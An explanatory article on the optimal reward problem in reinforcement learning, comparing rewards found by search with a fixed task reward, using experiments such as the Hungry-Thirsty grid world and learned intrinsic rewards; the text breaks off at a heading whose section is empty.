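# When searching over reward functions outperforms a fixed task reward

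## What is being compared, and where did the question come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a numerical signal. The designer decides what earns reward, and usually rewards success at the task itself, such as by giving a point for each game of chess won or each piece of rubbish a robot collects. Since the early 1990s, a small number of researchers have asked whether this produces the agents that do best at the task. The alternative is to search through many possible rewards, let agents learn under each, and keep the one whose agents perform best at the task. This search sometimes selects a reward other than the one that states the task.

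### Learning from reward

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a simulated animal simple enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary. It lives on a six-by-six grid with some internal walls. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners differ between animals but stay the same throughout each animal's life. The animal can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating removes its hunger for one time step. Drinking removes its thirst, which then has a 0.1 chance of returning at each later step. Eating fails while the animal is thirsty, so it cannot just stay beside the food.

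The *state* is what the learner has to go on at a given moment. Here that means the animal's two coordinates and whether it is hungry and thirsty, which makes 36 × 2 × 2 = 144 states. An *action* is one of its six choices. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. After each action the animal finds itself in a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, and it usually shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

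G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the setting for this animal, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

A *value function* is a prediction of return. The square next to the food may pay nothing and still have a high value, because a meal usually follows. The reward function is there from the start of life, whereas the animal has to learn the values. It does so by Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After every step the learner corrects one entry:

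Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the new state, b ranges over the actions available there, and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.1 and a meal gives a reward of 1. The first meal raises the entry for eating to 0.1. The entry for stepping onto the food square changes only when the animal next takes that step, and then rises only to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. The food's effect on the estimates spreads outwards one square at a time, so it can take much of the animal's life to reach the far corner.

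An animal that always took the action with the highest entry would tend to repeat the first thing that worked. The animal therefore needs some *exploration*, which it gets by acting at random with a small probability ε.

Many reinforcement learning tasks come in *episodes*, such as single games, after which the world resets but the learner keeps what it has learned. A *lifetime* is all the experience an agent gets, from its untrained start to its last step, and may contain many episodes. The animal on the grid lives for 75,000 steps without a reset, so its lifetime isn't divided into episodes. A score over the lifetime includes how the agent performs while it is still learning, as well as after it has become skilled.

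### One signal, two jobs

In the ordinary set-up, the same reward is used in two ways. The designer adds it up to judge how well the agent did, and the learning rule uses it as r in the update above. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these roles evaluation and guidance. They treat the designer's reward as an expression of preferences over behaviour, and the agent's reward as a parameter that the designer can set, like a learning rate, to whatever gives the best result. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe using one reward for both roles as a confound. They acknowledge that separating the two gives the designer one more thing to design.

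Standard practice already separates the two jobs a little. The animal on the grid learns with a discount factor of 0.99, but the experimenters count early and late meals equally. The discount is a setting of the learner, and few people would say that it changes the task. Giving the learner a different reward is a larger change of the same kind.

De Font-Reaulx (2026) draws a related distinction in philosophy. *Evidentialism about Reward* asks what reward corresponds to in people and argues that the signal that updates a mind's valuations is only evidence about what the mind is trying to obtain, not the thing itself. In that account, both the signal and the goal belong to the agent's own mind. In the engineering case, the standard of judgement belongs to the designer, and the agent need not represent it at all. An agent with an unusual reward pursues that reward rather than the designer's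 goal, which it serves only if the reward was chosen well.

### Fitness, task reward and searched reward

*Fitness* is the designer's measure of how well an agent did over its lifetime. The word comes from biology, where it refers to reproductive success. For the animal on the grid, fitness is the number of time steps on which it is not hungry, so water does not directly add to it.

The *task reward* translates fitness directly into a signal for the learner, and there is more than one way to do this. Suppose the animal receives c on each step when it is not hungry and a smaller number d on every other step. Over a life of T steps, n of them not hungry, its undiscounted total is dT + (c − d)n. Because c is greater than d, this total rises with n, so every such reward ranks whole lives exactly as fitness does. However, Singh and colleagues found that the best "simple" version, with d fixed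 at zero, performed very poorly compared with the best version with d free. Any claim to have beaten the task reward therefore depends on which task reward was used in the comparison.

A *searched reward* is a reward function that someone selected because agents learning from it scored high on fitness. The best one that Singh and colleagues found for this animal looks like this, beside a simple task reward that pays 1:

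| Animal's condition | Fitness gained | Simple task reward | Searched reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The searched reward penalises thirst in a hungry animal, although thirst as such costs no fitness.

Finding it takes two processes, one inside the other:

1. Take a candidate reward function.
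2. Draw an environment, in this case a placement of food and water, from the *environment distribution*: the set of environments an agent may face, with the probability of each.
3. Put an untrained animal there and let it learn for a whole lifetime from the candidate reward.
4. Measure its fitness.
5. Repeat with fresh animals in other environments and average the results to get the candidate's score. Then go on to the next candidate, and at the end keep the best.

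The third step is the *inner learning* and the rest is the *outer search*. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions this way. They tried each with a range of learning and exploration rates and scored it by its best result, so that a good reward function would not score poorly just because of a bad learning rate.

Each animal's table of Q-values is lost at the end of its life, and only the reward function carries over. The search over reward functions can therefore capture what is true for every animal, such as needing water before it can eat. The location of the water is specific to one environment, so each animal has to learn it afresh.

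### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Much of this work is described as research on intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, rather than for a specific rewarding outcome, which is extrinsic motivation. The term seems to date from a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which worked at mechanical puzzles for hours without any reward. In reinforcement learning, "extrinsic reward" usually means the task reward, and "intrinsic reward" means a signal for something like novelty, curiosity or play.

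Extrinsic and intrinsic reward can't be distinguished simply by whether they come from outside or inside the agent. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis point out that an animal's own brain generates all of its reward signals, and that most of them depend on conditions both inside and outside the body. For example, the signal for food depends on how full the animal is, and a signal for curiosity depends on what happens in the world.

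Two observations count against another proposal, that intrinsic reward is *secondary* reward. A secondary reward is something that becomes rewarding through experience because it predicts a built-in, *primary* reward such as food. Value functions play this role in reinforcement learning. If the proposal were right, children would come to like exploring only after finding many times that it led to food or comfort, but they explore very soon after birth. Secondary rewards also become less rewarding unless the primary reward keeps following them, while the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without one.

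Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are both primary and have the same origin. Animals evolved to like play, just as they evolved to like food, because those that liked it left more descendants. The two kinds of reward differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour affects reproductive success, which is a matter of degree. Sex affects it more directly than childhood play does, but even sex makes descendants only more likely, not certain.

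For animals this seems right. In a simulation, though, one end of the scale is clearly defined. The designer has written fitness down, so anyone can check whether a given reward ranks lives as fitness does. The task reward does, unlike a penalty for thirst. Singh and colleagues rely on this distinction themselves, since without it they would have no baseline. For the question of performance, then, the contrast between the task reward and a searched reward matters more than whether the searched reward resembles curiosity or thirst.

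### Where the question came from

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They simulated creatures in a world of plants, carnivores, walls and trees for shelter, and gave each creature two small neural networks. The action network chose its moves and changed with experience. The evaluation network scored the creature's current situation, and its inherited weights stayed fixed for life. If the score rose after a move, learning made that move more likely, and if it fell, less likely. Ackley and Littman did not specify a reward for finding plants or a penalty for meeting carnivores. Creatures whose inherited evaluation networks reinforced bad habits tended to die out. Ackley and Littman reported that learning and evolution together produced surviving populations more successfully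 than either did alone.

The original report included no statistical tests and left out enough detail to make the experiment hard to repeat. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each variant, with a cap of 2,000 steps per trial. Populations of neural-network creatures that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average. Those that only learned lasted 1,015, and those that only evolved lasted 837. Populations with fixed weights, which did neither, lasted 905. Combining learning and evolution therefore improved on learning alone by about 6%, though the cap may have left evolution little time to work. Evolution also shaped the action network that each creature started life with, so the 6% doesn't isolate the contribution of the inherited evaluations.

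Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that learning makes an animal better adapted only if the animal has some innate way of evaluating how its actions affect its fitness, such as pain. That evaluation has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

The 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues turned this biological theme into the optimisation problem of finding the reward function that maximises a particular agent's expected fitness over a distribution of environments. They objected that Ackley and Littman had evolved secondary rewards directly and had no theoretical framework. The objection is fair, because a score whose rises and falls drive learning acts as a value function. In Singh and colleagues' formulation, the search sets only the primary reward, and each agent learns its own values. Many of the 3,240 candidate reward functions beat the best task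 reward, and all of those penalised thirst.

Singh and colleagues wanted to understand where rewards come from, and they were not offering exhaustive search as a practical method. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, makes this observation and then asks the engineer's question: given a problem, can one find another reward from which the agent learns faster? Later that line of work produced a list. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, bred reward functions as small computer programs and named three classes of problem where such a search "might be particularly useful":

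- distributions of environments, where the same reward has to serve agents in many different settings, as when food and water change corners from one animal to the next;
- non-stationary environments, whose rules or payoffs change during a single lifetime, as they would if the food moved halfway through;
- short agent lifetimes, which end before the agent has had time to learn the best behaviour.

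In the same year, Sorg and colleagues proposed more broadly that a different reward helps when the agent is limited, for instance in how far ahead it can plan or how much it can perceive. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) continues this research, evolving rewards by simulating births and deaths. It lists the 2009 work among earlier attempts with single agents.

The experiment with the animal on the grid cannot show which of these conditions matters, because they were all present at once. Food and water had twelve possible placements, every life ended after 75,000 steps, and the learner's only deliberate exploration was an occasional random move. Any of these might account for the advantage of penalising thirst. The winning reward was also the best of 3,240 candidates, so its lead may be partly due to luck. The question is therefore which of the proposed conditions produce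 a gain, and how one could tell.

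## How can an agent do better at its task by pursuing something else?

A reward affects fitness only through the agent's behaviour, which also depends on how the agent learns, what it can sense and how far ahead it plans. If an agent always found the behaviour that served its reward best, the designer could do no better than give it the task reward. Real agents make mistakes, and another reward may lead them to make fewer or less serious ones. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program that receives a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. These rewards match the goal exactly, but the program receives them only at the end of a game, so it learns little about individual moves. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen gives it feedback much earlier, even though taking queens isn't the goal. A program that could foresee the outcome of every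 move would not need the extra reward.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues express the search over rewards as a single formula. Sorg calls the task of solving it the *optimal reward problem*:

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R_A} 𝔼_{E ∼ P} 𝔼_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩} [F(h)]

In words, r* is the reward that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness, averaged over the environments it may face and over the chance events of each life. The symbols have these meanings:

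- *A* is the agent, including its learning rule, memory, senses and settings. *A(r)* is that agent learning from reward r.
- *R_A* is the set of candidate rewards. It depends on the agent, which must be able to work out its reward from what it observes and remembers.
- *P* is the environment distribution, and *E* is one environment drawn from it.
- *h* is the history of one lifetime: everything the agent observed and did. The same agent, reward and environment can produce many histories, and ⟨A(r), E⟩ gives the probability of each.
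- *F* is fitness, which turns a history into a number.
- 𝔼 is an average weighted by probability, and *arg max* picks the r that makes this average highest.

For the animal on the grid, R_A was the set of 3,240 candidates.

Fitness does not depend on how much r the agent collected, so the agent with the highest fitness may have collected very little r. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), by contrast, evaluates limited agents by the reward they receive.

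Because r affects the outcome only through A, a change to the agent can change which reward is best, even if the world and task stay the same. Sorg shows this with a Q-learning agent on a grid that has worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 and a fish is worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lives of different lengths. When the agent chose a random action 10% of the time, the best reward led it to eat worms in lives of up to 25,000 steps and to catch fish in longer ones. An agent that acted at random more often was more likely to eat the worm on the way, so its life had to be longer still before the best reward led it to catch fish.

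The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In lives of between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish, but not enough time afterwards to make up for the effort of learning. The best reward for those lives penalised eating fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm.

### What "never worse" guarantees

Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with the optimal reward never has lower expected fitness than the same agent with the task reward. This is true by definition as long as the search includes the task reward, because the optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected fitness. It would be true even of agents that learned nothing, so it is not evidence that searching helps. Only experiments can show whether the optimal reward is strictly better, and by how much.

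Suppose an agent may be in either of two environments, E1 and E2, and there are three candidate rewards. A is the task reward.

| Reward | Fitness in E1 | Fitness in E2 | Average if E1 has probability 0.3 | Average if E1 has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (task reward) | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| C | 12 | 0 | 3.6 | 10.8 |

If E1 has probability p, expected fitness is 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p under A, 8 − p under B and 12p under C. B and C tie at p = 8/13, or about 0.62. B is best below that point and C is best above it. A, the task reward, is never best, though it comes close at the tie, where it scores 6.9 and the other two score 7.4.

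The guarantee applies to the average score, not to each agent's score, and only under the distribution used in the search. With p = 0.9, the search selects C, and the one agent in ten that lands in E2 scores 0, though it would have scored 2 with the task reward. If the designer selects C believing that p is 0.9, but p is really 0.3, the agents average 3.6 and would have done better with the task reward.

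Sometimes there is no fixed distribution to use. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this point about populations in which every agent learns. Each agent is part of the others' environment, so the best reward for each changes as the others change their behaviour.

All six fitness values in the table come from one agent, and a longer life or a different learning rate could change all of them. The guarantee also assumes a perfect search. In practice, the designer tries only some of the possible rewards and estimates their scores from a limited number of lives, so a reward that is worse than the task reward can score higher by luck. Singh and colleagues say their argument requires only rewards that do better than others, not the true optimum.

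The guarantee also doesn't account for the computation the search requires. Bratman and colleagues call it *weak mitigation* when a better reward exists, however hard it is to find. They call it *strong mitigation* only if the designer still gets a better result when the search draws on the same computing budget.

Finally, "never worse" does not mean that the best behaviour under r* is the best behaviour for the task. Potential-based shaping does guarantee this, because it adds reward according to a formula that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a method that searches for the best weights on added rewards, and notes that the method has no theorem guaranteeing this.

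### When the task reward is enough

Bratman and colleagues state that for an agent with unlimited abilities, the optimal reward does no better than the task reward. A limited agent's behaviour under reward B amounts to a rule that turns the history so far into a next action, and an unlimited agent could follow the same rule. Given the task reward, the unlimited agent picks the rule with the highest expected fitness. It therefore does at least as well as the limited agent does with B or C, and no search over rewards can improve its performance.

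An unlimited agent in this sense can still be uncertain about its environment. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, compare learners with a *Bayes-optimal* one, which starts with the correct probability for each environment it might be in, updates these probabilities with every observation, and takes into account what each action will teach it. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or lose 5 by crawling to a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of being the better source of food. A Bayes-optimal caterpillar weighs this loss against the chance of better meals afterwards, knowing that it can come back. If it gives little weight to future rewards, it stays on the weed and never learns whether the bush is better. It will sometimes miss better food, but no other policy has a higher expected return.

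Ordinary learners misjudge the value of their actions. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a learner falls short of the Bayes-optimal learner by the total of what it loses at each step when it takes the action that looks best to it but another is better. An added reward can therefore help only by changing some of those choices. Many learners ignore the value of information, and a reward for novelty makes up for this. Learners may also start with wrong ideas about which situations are promising. A robot learning to dribble a ball does not know at first that it should stay close to the ball, and a reward for closeness supplies that knowledge. These rewards do harm where they don't match the real value. An agent rewarded for seeing things it cannot predict may spend its time in front of a television that changes channels at random.

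The task reward is enough, then, when all of the following hold:

- The agent understands its world from the start, or lives long enough to learn about it and for its early mistakes to matter little.
- It can compute the best policy from what it knows.
- It can represent that policy, which includes sensing and remembering whatever the policy depends on.
- It adds up reward in the same way as the designer adds up fitness.

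The animal on the grid did not meet the last condition, because it discounted later meals and the experimenters did not. Sorg notes that this mismatch is common with Q-learning agents. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent prefers one meal now to two meals 100 steps later, because it values the later two at 2 × 0.37 = 0.74. Such an agent could learn perfectly from the task reward and still not maximize fitness.

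These conditions also assume that a task reward exists. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites a theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a reward that depends only on the current step can express a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers x to y and y to z to also prefer x to z. If a designer's preferences break any of the axioms, there is no task reward of this kind to compare a searched reward with.

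### An argument from evolution

Economists came to a similar view by asking why people enjoy food and sex when evolution selects only for leaving descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that these pleasures make up for what people don't understand about the consequences of their actions.

Their model involves a single decision, such as whether an animal should eat something it has found. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Let Δ be the true difference that eating makes to the chance of success, and δ the animal's own estimate of that difference. The animal gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and y from the act of eating, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore eats whenever δ + y is above zero, whereas it should eat whenever Δ is above zero. Natural selection favours the value of y that leads to the most successes,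 and Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this value satisfies

𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The animal is undecided when δ = −y, so the equation requires that eating make no difference on average in those cases. If the animal's estimates are always right, the best y is zero, which means caring only about success. If its estimates are wrong when it is undecided, it does better with some liking for food or some aversion to it.

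One of their examples illustrates the size of the effect. If the animal eats, its chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows what it is. If it does not eat, the chance is always 1/3, but the animal doesn't know this and relies on a meaningless signal, also spread evenly from 0 to 1, which it mistakes for the true chance. The best y is then 1/3. On average, the animal succeeds 50% of the time if it cares only about success and 52.5% of the time if it also likes eating. An animal that knew the true chances would succeed 55.6% of the time without liking eating, so the liking closes a little under half of the gap between 50% and 55.6%.

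Only errors in close decisions matter here. An animal may overestimate the benefit of eating on average and still do better with an extra liking for food, if it underestimates the benefit when it is undecided about whether to eat. A designer therefore can't work out the best reward from an agent's average error, which is one reason to search by trying rewards out.

The argument assumes that evolution can change an animal's likings more easily than its beliefs. In the model, the animal uses one fixed rule to turn every signal into an estimate. If evolution could fit the rule to each kind of signal, the animal would judge correctly and y would be zero. Samuelson and Swinkels reply that a small mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, while inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would be vastly harder to evolve. This is convincing for animals but less so for software, where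 the designer can often improve the learning rule, the memory or the starting estimates directly, and may gain more from that than from changing the reward.

The model also leaves out learning, since the animal decides only once. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utilities fill a gap in an animal's predictions, but call it absurd to suppose that evolution would make no use of memory. An animal with a memory could correct some of its own errors. How much it would still need inborn likings and fears depends on whether those errors give any warning. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp full of poisonous snakes with a poisonous mushroom. Each visit to the swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while the mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier,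 but most people who eat it learn to avoid it. People who cross the swamp get no warning, so an inborn fear of snakes is more useful than an inborn aversion to the mushroom.

Samuelson and Swinkels write that options with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, so Korb and Brumley seem to misread them when they also accuse them of holding that utilities are unrelated to fitness. Korb and Brumley simulated the model in three set-ups and found tiny average correlations between utility and fitness: −0.013, about zero and +0.012. But in each set-up, either the animals' estimates already favoured the better action or the two actions were equally good. There was little to correct, so the simulations are a weak test of whether such corrections help.

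Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, develop the idea in a form closer to a searched reward. They separate facts that hold for many generations, such as that food is nourishing, from local facts, such as where the food is today. At one extreme, an individual who knew both kinds would need to care only about offspring. At the other, utility could specify the right action for every circumstance, making the individual an automaton. Rayo and Robson prove that a utility between these extremes, made up of offspring plus a correction for each action, can lead to the best choice that both kinds of knowledge allow. The proof assumes, among other things, that the actions reinforce one another or at least don't interfere. When a reward is searched for, the outer search similarly captures the lasting facts, and the inner learning picks up the local ones.

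Their automaton also illustrates a risk in searching over rewards. If the set of candidates is very flexible and there is only one environment, the search may select a reward function that simply rewards each correct action. The search has then solved the task itself and left the agent little to learn.

### What should happen as the limits are lifted

Researchers have proposed several conditions under which a searched reward outperforms the task reward, and in all of them the agent is limited, or *bounded*. An agent with a short life has too little data, and an agent in a changing world relies on outdated estimates. Other agents cannot plan far enough ahead to compute the best policy, or cannot perceive what that policy depends on.

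Variety in the environments an agent might face also belongs on this list, but only because it can give the agent more to learn than it can manage. Sorg points out that drawing one of several environments is equivalent to facing a single environment that begins with a random draw. An agent without limits would handle that draw like any other uncertainty, so variety alone gives a searched reward no advantage. A searched reward can also help without variety. In the example with rewards A, B and C, another reward outperforms the task reward even when the agent is certain to be in E1.

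If this account is right, the advantage of a reward found by search should shrink as the designer eases the limitation that causes it, for instance by giving the agent a longer lifetime, deeper planning or a better memory. The advantage should disappear once the agent has no such limitations.

The decline need not be steady. An agent so limited that it acts at random cannot benefit from any reward. Sorg and colleagues therefore expect the gain to be greatest at some intermediate level of limitation, and they found this with planners of limited depth. Samuelson and Swinkels give examples in which the best y falls as the animal's information becomes more useful, in one case from 3/8 to 1/8. But they also construct a case where the animal needs a correction only in the situation it is better informed about.

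Removing one limit may also leave others. If a searched reward still outperforms the task reward in very long lives, the agent may still be planning badly or discounting meals that the designer counts in full. If the searched reward still did better after every limit was removed, that would suggest a fault in the comparison, such as a supposed task reward that doesn't rank lives in order of fitness.

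## Does it help to choose one reward for many different environments?

A single reward for many environments is a compromise. In the earlier example with two environments, the task reward averaged 4.4 when E1 had a probability of 0.3, and the best single reward, B, averaged 7.7. A designer who knew where each agent was going could do better still by giving C to the agents in E1 and B to the agents in E2. They would then average 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 8 = 9.2. The same holds for any set of environments. If environment i has probability pᵢ, and Fᵢ(r) is the expected fitness of an agent that learns from reward r there, then

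Σᵢ pᵢ max_r Fᵢ(r) ≥ max_r Σᵢ pᵢ Fᵢ(r)

The left side is the result of searching separately for each environment, and the right side is the result of searching once for all of them. The task reward scores the same in both cases, so sharing one searched reward can reduce the gain over the task reward but cannot increase it.

Designers have reason to accept this loss. They often don't know which environment an agent will face, and a reward selected in only one environment may be useless elsewhere because it can contain the solution to that environment.

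### When the reward contains the answer

Suppose that the food and water on the six-by-six grid were in the same corners for every animal. Let π* be the best policy for that arrangement, and consider this reward:

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π*(s), and 0 otherwise

An animal with this reward function gets a reward immediately after every correct move, so it doesn't have to work out later consequences. Even if it considered only the next reward, it would need to try each of its six actions at most once in a state to know what to do there. Its fitness would be far higher than with the task reward, but only because the search had already solved the task. If someone then moved the food, the function would still reward the animal for walking to the old corner.

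A less blatant leak, such as a reward for each step towards the food corner, has much the same effect, and a search over flexible reward functions could easily find one.

Rewarding a particular route helps only in environments where that route is right. Food and water have twelve possible arrangements, so a reward tailored to one of them suits one animal in twelve. A search that averages over all twelve will favour rewards that are useful in most of them. This leads to the division of labour described earlier, in which the reward captures what the environments share and each animal learns the rest. Singh and colleagues add that the environments also have the agent itself in common. A reward selected across all of them can therefore also compensate for a weakness in the agent's learning rule.

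Varying the environments doesn't always prevent the leak. If a reward function's inputs identify which of the twelve arrangements the animal is in, and the function is flexible enough, it can encode a separate answer for each one. Whether a set of environments is varied enough therefore depends on what inputs the candidate rewards have and how much they can store.

### The thirst penalty

The simulated animal's world, called the Hungry-Thirsty domain, was designed so that no candidate reward could reveal where the food was. All 3,240 candidates depended only on whether the animal was hungry and thirsty, although they could still penalise thirst.

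Under the task reward, drinking brings no immediate benefit. It gains value only after the animal has eaten and the value of the meal has spread back to the water, which is at least five moves away. Under the best searched reward, a drink immediately raises a hungry animal's reward from −0.05 to −0.01 per step, so the animal can learn to visit water before it has learned that drinking helps it eat.

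Singh and colleagues plotted the highest fitness they found for each size of thirst penalty and saw a narrow peak at 0.04. Only penalties near this peak did better than the best reward without a penalty. When the penalty was too large, the animals were free of thirst much more of the time but did not eat often enough.

Negative rewards also encourage exploration, an effect unrelated to water. The animal's estimates start close to zero. If each hungry step gives a reward of −0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1, trying an action lowers its estimate to about −0.005, so untried actions look better. With a reward of zero for hungry steps, the estimates stay near zero and the animal lacks this incentive to explore. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why the simple task reward did so badly. The better version of the task reward could also be negative on hungry steps, so it could encourage exploration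 in the same way. The thirst penalty's lead over that version is therefore the fairer measure of what the search added, and Singh and colleagues found it statistically significant (p < 0.00001).

Each animal learned the rest for itself. One that Singh and colleagues examined had learned to go up and down the corridor between its food and its water. It rarely visited other parts of the grid, and its policy there was mostly random.

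This fits the division of labour, but it doesn't show that the variety of environments caused the gain. Singh and colleagues did not repeat the search with food and water in fixed corners. Even with fixed locations, an untrained animal would still have to discover that it needs water, so the thirst penalty would probably help it too.

### Evolving the reward instead

Niekum used the same domain but replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, in which each reward function is a small program and the search keeps and alters the best programs of each generation. With the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward gave higher fitness than the best reward from the exhaustive search. Niekum attributes this to precision, because genetic programming could use any number, while the exhaustive search was limited to a fixed list of values.

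Niekum then added the animal's two coordinates as inputs. This made the set of possible rewards much larger, and the search with four inputs lagged behind the search with two for about ten generations before overtaking it and ending slightly ahead. If the food never moved between lives, a reward that used coordinates could leak the food's location. Across twelve arrangements, coordinates can convey only general information, such as that food and water are always in corners. Niekum doesn't say how the evolved rewards used them.

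In two further runs, the programs also received two or four *distractors*, random whole numbers from 0 to 4 unrelated to the task. Evolution slowed only a little. Niekum takes this as a sign that the method may work in larger problems with many variables. That seems optimistic, because a reward that depends on pure noise is erratic in every environment, which makes noise the easiest kind of irrelevant input to reject. An input that happened to correlate with success only in the environments used for the search would be harder to reject. The experiment could not have revealed such an input, because there were only twelve arrangements and any new animal would be in one of them.

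The fuller study by Niekum and colleagues added the evolved function to the usual reward instead of replacing it, and reported that the resulting rewards were better than the task-based one. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, comments there that the improvement was statistically significant but looks slight in the static case, where food and water stay in place throughout an agent's life. The improvement was larger when the environment changed during an agent's life and when agents were short-lived.

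This is one reader's summary of the graphs, but it is consistent with the earlier argument that variety alone gives a searched reward no advantage. An animal with plenty of time in a static world can learn from the task reward that it needs water, and then does only slightly worse than an animal with a better reward.

Researchers still run exhaustive searches like the one from 2009. A paper in the proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) scored 312,130 reward functions, which combined the task reward with terms for expectations and comparisons. It tested each function over 300 lifetimes, each in a newly drawn environment, for a total of almost 94 million lifetimes in the stationary environments alone.

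### Rewards with a memory

In all these experiments, the reward was a fixed function of the animal's current situation. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) instead computed the reward with a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. The network took in the agent's whole life so far, including every state, action and task reward, and produced the reward for the latest step. A gradient method adjusted the network over many lifetimes to raise the total task reward agents collected per lifetime. Every agent began with a random policy and learned only from the network's rewards.

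They tested the method in three small grid worlds that stay the same throughout a life:

| World | Same in every life | Different in each life | What the learned reward came to encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | There is one invisible goal | Where the goal is | Going to unvisited places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | The range of values for each of three objects | The exact values | Trying A and C, then repeating the better one; avoiding B |
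| Key-Box | The agent needs a key to open any of three boxes | The exact values of the boxes | Fetching the key, then exploring the boxes and exploiting the best |

Random ABC is the clearest example of what can be known in advance. In each life, the value of A is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. An agent that always went to C would average 0.25 per episode, while one that knew whether A or C was better in its own life would average about 0.40. A first visit to A yields 0 on average, which is 0.25 less than another visit to C, but the extra 0.15 per episode makes up for this within two episodes. B is never worth visiting. Someone who knew the ranges could work this out, but an agent that starts with no knowledge has to visit B to find out.

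Zheng and colleagues plotted the learned reward over a lifetime in which A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. In the first episode it favoured A. In the second it favoured whichever of A and C the agent had not tried. From the third onward it favoured A, the better of the two. It was negative for B throughout.

In Empty Rooms, each life had 200 episodes, and an episode ended when the agent reached the goal. Agents with the learned reward improved faster than agents with the task reward alone or with the task reward plus a bonus for visiting places they had rarely been. The bonus helped agents search, but it kept drawing them away from the goal after they had found it. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the goal was found, since each life had only one goal.

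Key-Box is the environment most like the example of the animal that needs water before it can eat. The positions of the agent, the key and the boxes changed in every episode, which gave more than three billion possible states, and collecting the key earned no task reward. Agents trained with the task reward never learned to open a box. Agents trained with the learned reward performed almost as well as a near-optimal strategy that Zheng and colleagues had designed by hand.

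The results are averages over 30 random seeds, so a few lucky runs probably don't explain them. But the comparison was uneven, because the learned reward was developed over many earlier lifetimes in the same family of worlds, while the agents it was compared with carried nothing over from earlier lifetimes. The experiments show that a reward function can store such knowledge and that a new agent can benefit from it, but not that the reward is the best place to store it.

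The learned reward also had a memory that the agents lacked. An agent kept only the changes to its policy from one episode to the next, whereas the reward network could immediately store the fact that A was worth 0.2. Performance fell sharply when Zheng and colleagues replaced the network with one that received only the current step. A simple reward function like the thirst penalty could not have produced these results.

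Giving the reward network a memory also weakens the protection that variety gives against a leak. The network cannot store the goal's location in advance, because it changes with each life. But once an agent finds the goal, the network can reward every step toward it for the rest of that life. The reward function is then doing some of the inner learning, so the original division, in which the reward holds the shared facts and the agent discovers the local ones, no longer holds.

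### Why not pass on a policy?

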